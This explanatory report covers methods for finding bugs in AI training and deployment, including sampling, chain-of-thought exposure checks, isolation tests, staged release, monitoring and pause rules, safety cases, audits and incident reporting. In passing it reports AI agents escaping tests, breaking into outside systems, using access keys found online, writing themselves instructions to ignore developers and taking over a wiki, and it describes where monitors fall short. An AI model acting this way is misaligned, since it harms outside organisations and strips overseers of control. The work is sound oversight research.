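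Choosing which part of training to sample can make faulty episodes much easier to find. Anthropic's smaller error was concentrated near the end of training, and Redwood suggests auditing the most influential parts of training more heavily. Suppose 0.01 percent of all episodes were faulty, all in the last 1 percent of the run. They would make up 1 percent of that part, so 300 random samples from it would probably include at least one.

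Sampling works less well before a company has trained its first model with a new set of tasks, because the company may not yet have a representative sample to read. But sampling can still catch the bug before the company trains its next one. That might have protected Claude Mythos Preview, since the same error had already affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

Redwood also proposed a check, a form of metamorphic testing, that needs no human reader. A program takes a finished attempt, changes only the chain of thought, and runs the scoring code on both versions. If the reward changes, the scoring code has access to the chain of thought.

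A grader may give the same attempt a different score each time, which makes small effects hard to detect. Suppose its scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, and the altered reasoning lowers them by 0.1 points on average. It would take about 1,800 pairs for the average difference to reach three times its standard error, which is large enough to rule out chance fairly confidently. A more blatant change would be easier to detect. If the program inserted "I will cheat on this task and hide it", and this lowered scores by 2 points on average, five pairs would be enough. A harmless change may also have no effect on a grader that penalizes only certain remarks.

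Both checks look for direct exposure, so they would miss any spillover from training on a model's answers. OpenAI's detector found real cases of exposure in the company's past training runs. This is the best evidence that automatic checks work, although the models had already learned from those cases by the time the detector found them.

Companies can similarly test isolation by trying to break it. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company has teams of its strongest models continually try to reach the internet from inside its training systems, or to contact agents they are supposed to be kept apart from. Even a simple connection test might have exposed the open connection in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests. But even if these models fail to escape, a more capable model might find a way out.

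### Planting bugs

Reviewers who find 30 bugs in a program don't know whether that is nearly all of them. In the early 1970s, Harlan Mills of IBM suggested a way to estimate how many remain. Someone secretly adds known bugs to the program, and the share of these that the reviewers find is an estimate of the share of real bugs they find.

Suppose someone plants 20 bugs, and the reviewers find 15 of them, or three quarters, along with 30 real ones. If they also found three quarters of the real bugs, there were 30 ÷ 0.75 = 40 real bugs, and 10 remain. In general, if reviewers find m of M planted bugs and n real ones, the estimated total number of real bugs is nM/m.

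This estimate is rough even when the method works perfectly. If reviewers find 15 of 20 planted bugs, they could be finding anywhere from about 51 to 91 percent of all bugs, so about 3 to 29 could remain. Planting more bugs would narrow the range.

A larger problem is that planted bugs may be easier to find than real ones. If the reviewers find 75 percent of the planted bugs but only 30 percent of the real ones, there were 100 real bugs and 70 remain, not the estimated 10. There is some evidence of this in AI code. The torchtest2 tool, for example, did much better on planted bugs than on real ones. Planting bugs is therefore better for showing that reviewers are bad than that they are good, because reviewers who miss half of the easy bugs probably miss at least half of the hard ones.

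Developers can make the planted bugs more realistic by reusing old ones. OpenAI used a similar method to test a monitor for a model that its employees used for long tasks. It replayed a small set of situations in which the model had previously done things it shouldn't, this time with new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be of low severity. However, OpenAI built the safeguards after seeing these failures, so they may catch a smaller share of new ones.

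The idea of planting bugs came partly from SAGE, an American air-defence system. Its operators watched radar screens for hours, and false aircraft kept them alert and showed how well they were watching. AI companies could test an alarm the same way, by regularly sending it an event that should set it off. When FirstEnergy's alarms stopped in 2003, an hourly test would probably have alerted its operators. If a chatbot company sent its filter a known dangerous request every hour, it would not take five weeks to notice that the filter's threshold was set to 80 on a scale from 0 to 1.

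### Releasing to a few users first

In a staged release, a company gives a new version to a small share of users, watches for trouble, then gradually extends it to everyone. If something goes wrong, engineers return users to the old version.

Suppose a chatbot answers a billion requests a day, and a bug makes one answer in 10,000 fail. A full release would cause 100,000 failures on the first day. A release to 1 percent of users would cause 1,000, which is still more than enough for engineers to notice if the failures are visible. CrowdStrike's faulty file was well suited to a limited first release because it crashed computers immediately. If the company had sent the file to 1 percent of its customers' machines first and stopped there, about 85,000 computers might have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

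Staged release is much less useful against rare failures. If a service handles a billion requests a day and a bug affects one request in a billion, running the new version on 1 percent of traffic for a week has about a 7 percent chance of exposing the bug. The company would probably extend the release to everyone and then have about one failure a day. An attacker who knows about the bug can also wait until everyone has the new version.

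Trials can also miss failures that take time to develop. The Claude Code bug that deleted the model's reasoning appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, so a trial of short sessions would have missed it. A one-week trial will miss any bug that appears only after a month of continuous use. In 2025, Anthropic released changes to a small group first and still missed three server bugs, which gave users worse answers but didn't cause crashes.

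If a bug's first failure is irreparable, a small trial of the new version reduces the total risk only if the bug also causes milder failures that reveal it, or if engineers learn something else from the trial. The irreparable failure is unlikely to happen during the trial, but if engineers learn nothing, the risk per request once everyone has the new version is the same as it would have been without a trial.

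Rollback helps only if the earlier version was safer and engineers know which change to undo. Knight Capital's rollback made its losses grow faster. An earlier AI model may also have the same fault as the newer one. For example, replacing Mythos Preview with Opus 4.6 because of the exposed chain of thought would not solve the problem, since Opus 4.6 had the same fault in its training.

OpenAI describes a different kind of staging, based on what a model can do and who can use it. Models start in isolated research environments, then go to employees, and finally to outside users, with a safety review before each step. This gives the company a chance to find bugs while the model is still easy to stop. Some risk remains at the internal stage, because employees use the model for practical work.

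### Monitoring and the decision to stop

After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI extended its monitoring to more of the work in which models use tools. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a system with two levels. Classifiers, small programs that label activity as suspicious or not, examine the model's internal calculations as it produces each token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. The investigators check the model's actions and available reasoning for signs of theft, destruction or unauthorised access.

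OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. If the alert is about a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff then have another 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. The monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the models it covers.

Even if everyone follows these rules, a faulty run could continue for an hour, which is longer than Knight Capital took to lose $460 million. In September, the run in which an agent contacted a public chatbot continued for about two and a half hours after the alarm. Later that month, OpenAI proposed pausing a run automatically after a serious alert. This would remove the slowest step, but every false alarm would then interrupt useful work.

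This sort of monitoring can catch a model exploiting a bug in its isolation, because the model has to do something visible to exploit it. It is unlikely to catch a wrongly averaged loss, which doesn't make a model do anything suspicious. A monitor can also have bugs, so it needs regular tests.

Users notice some of the failures that monitors miss. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes an approach in which a reasoning model reads users' responses to an answer to work out whether the model that gave the answer did something wrong. This can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for, but it depends on users reacting, which they rarely do when they can't see the error.

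### Safety cases

Each of the measures so far deals with part of the problem, and a safety case is meant to combine them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers use them too.

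A safety case starts with a claim, such as "this training run will not damage anyone else's computers". The developers divide it into smaller claims: the model cannot reach the internet, a monitor will notice if it tries, and someone can stop the run in time. They give evidence for each. An engineer might support the first claim with results from connection tests, and the last with the time it took to stop a run in a recent drill.

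A safety case can expose a bug by making people notice that a claim has no evidence behind it. A reviewer who asked for evidence that Anthropic's cybersecurity tests were isolated might have discovered that they were not. A safety case is less likely to help with a bug nobody has imagined, such as the missing check in a compiler, because no claim would cover it.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) argued that structured safety documents "should be required" before anyone continues reinforcement learning on a leading model. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because the behaviour of AI is harder to predict than that of aircraft or nuclear plants.

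Several of OpenAI's guidelines for safer training would help against bugs. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that they include reviewing training data by hand as well as with AI agents, hiding the chain of thought from automated graders, and storing uneditable records of what agents did. Such records help investigators find the cause of a failure and check whether it happened before, though they don't prevent it. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning and do not cover deployment.

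By 18 November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases, apparently voluntarily. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets Californian and EU rules, applies risk assessments to models deployed to outside users and, in some cases, to models used internally. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi doubts the training guidelines would be enough but thinks following them fully would be a huge improvement on current practice.

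There is little direct evidence that safety cases make systems safer. Industries that use them often have good safety records, but they also have inspectors, trained operators and decades of accident reports. A safety case can also miss serious dangers. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers because the people who wrote it assumed the Nimrod was safe after 30 years of flying and treated the work as paperwork. Ariane 5's engineers similarly trusted old guidance software because it had worked before.

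### Outside audits

People who want to release a product may not be the best judges of its safety case. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that much of the safety testing still takes place inside the companies that build the models.

Illinois will be the first American state to require outside audits. Its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and most of the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). From 1 January 2028, these companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also pay for an annual audit by an independent organisation with technical expertise.

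The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law and whether its internal controls work. According to *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026), the audits confirm that companies meet their own standards. An auditor could therefore discover that nobody is checking the inputs to a company's scoring code, if the company promised to check them. Without such a promise, the auditor may have no reason to ask, and the law does not appear to require anyone to search the code for bugs.

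An annual audit is also slow compared with AI development. The error in Anthropic's scoring code affected models that the company released in February and April of the same year, and it could have released and replaced both between two audits. A company that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation. That is at most 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of any company the law covers, so bad publicity may be a stronger reason to comply.

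No Illinois audit has taken place yet, but less formal outside reviews have been useful. Anthropic discovered its fourth break-in while gathering records for METR, and Redwood's questions led OpenAI to add details to its account of the exposed chain of thought. Both companies had agreed to cooperate, and a company that does so only because a law requires it may act differently.

### Reporting incidents

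When a company reports a failure, it can help others find the same bug. In July 2026, for example, Anthropic began the search that uncovered its break-ins only because OpenAI had disclosed an escape from one of its own tests.

OpenAI has since tried to make such disclosures more regular. On 16 September it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with six reports of unexpected behaviour. Any employee can flag a case, and according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, technical staff decide whether to publish it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* lists targets of six business days for straightforward cases and 12 for those that need a minor investigation. Complicated cases have no fixed timetable.

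One of the six reports involved an ordinary bug. Several agents working together on a spreadsheet could not open each other's files, so they shared the spreadsheet by uploading it to a public website. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* says that a faulty file system configuration contributed to this, and that OpenAI has fixed it. The article also says that OpenAI took ten days to discover that a model had used access keys it found online, and 22 days to discover that a model had written itself instructions to ignore its developers.

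A voluntary system depends on what the company wants to reveal. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents took over a disused German wiki in the spring, and that officials at the company knew but chose not to disclose it. OpenAI replied that this was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. It acknowledged some other incidents only after outsiders made them public. The framework is meant for reporting model misbehaviour, so it would not normally cover a silent bug that made a model slightly worse.

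Some incident reporting is compulsory. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the authorities. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure, even if the model caused them only indirectly. California also requires reporting under SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, according to TensorFeed.

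| Rule | Deadline | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Without undue delay | In force |
| California, SB 53 | 15 days | In force |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| OpenAI's framework | Aims to publish within 6 or 12 business days, with no limit for complicated cases | Voluntary |

These laws begin to apply late in the life of a bug. In a version of the Illinois bill that the Illinois General Assembly published before it became law, most kinds of "critical safety incident" required that someone had already been harmed. One exception was for models that deceive their developers to get around controls. If the final law uses the same definition, a company usually won't have to report a dangerous bug that it finds before anyone is hurt. An error that exposed the chain of thought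 probably wouldn't count either, even if it made later safety tests less reliable.

OpenAI wants the rules to go further. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) calls on the company's behalf for national rules on incident reporting and independent assessment. He also wants companies to notify any organisation whose security their models broke through during testing, if the models reached protected systems or confidential data. This notification requirement would cover Anthropic's four break-ins, but not a bug that someone caught in time.

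Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report such near misses confidentially to a programme run by NASA, which removes names and shares what it learns. The reports cannot show how common a problem is, because reporting is voluntary, but they can reveal a danger before it causes a crash. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi. That body could run a similar programme for AI if the companies were willing to tell their competitors about bugs that nobody else had noticed.
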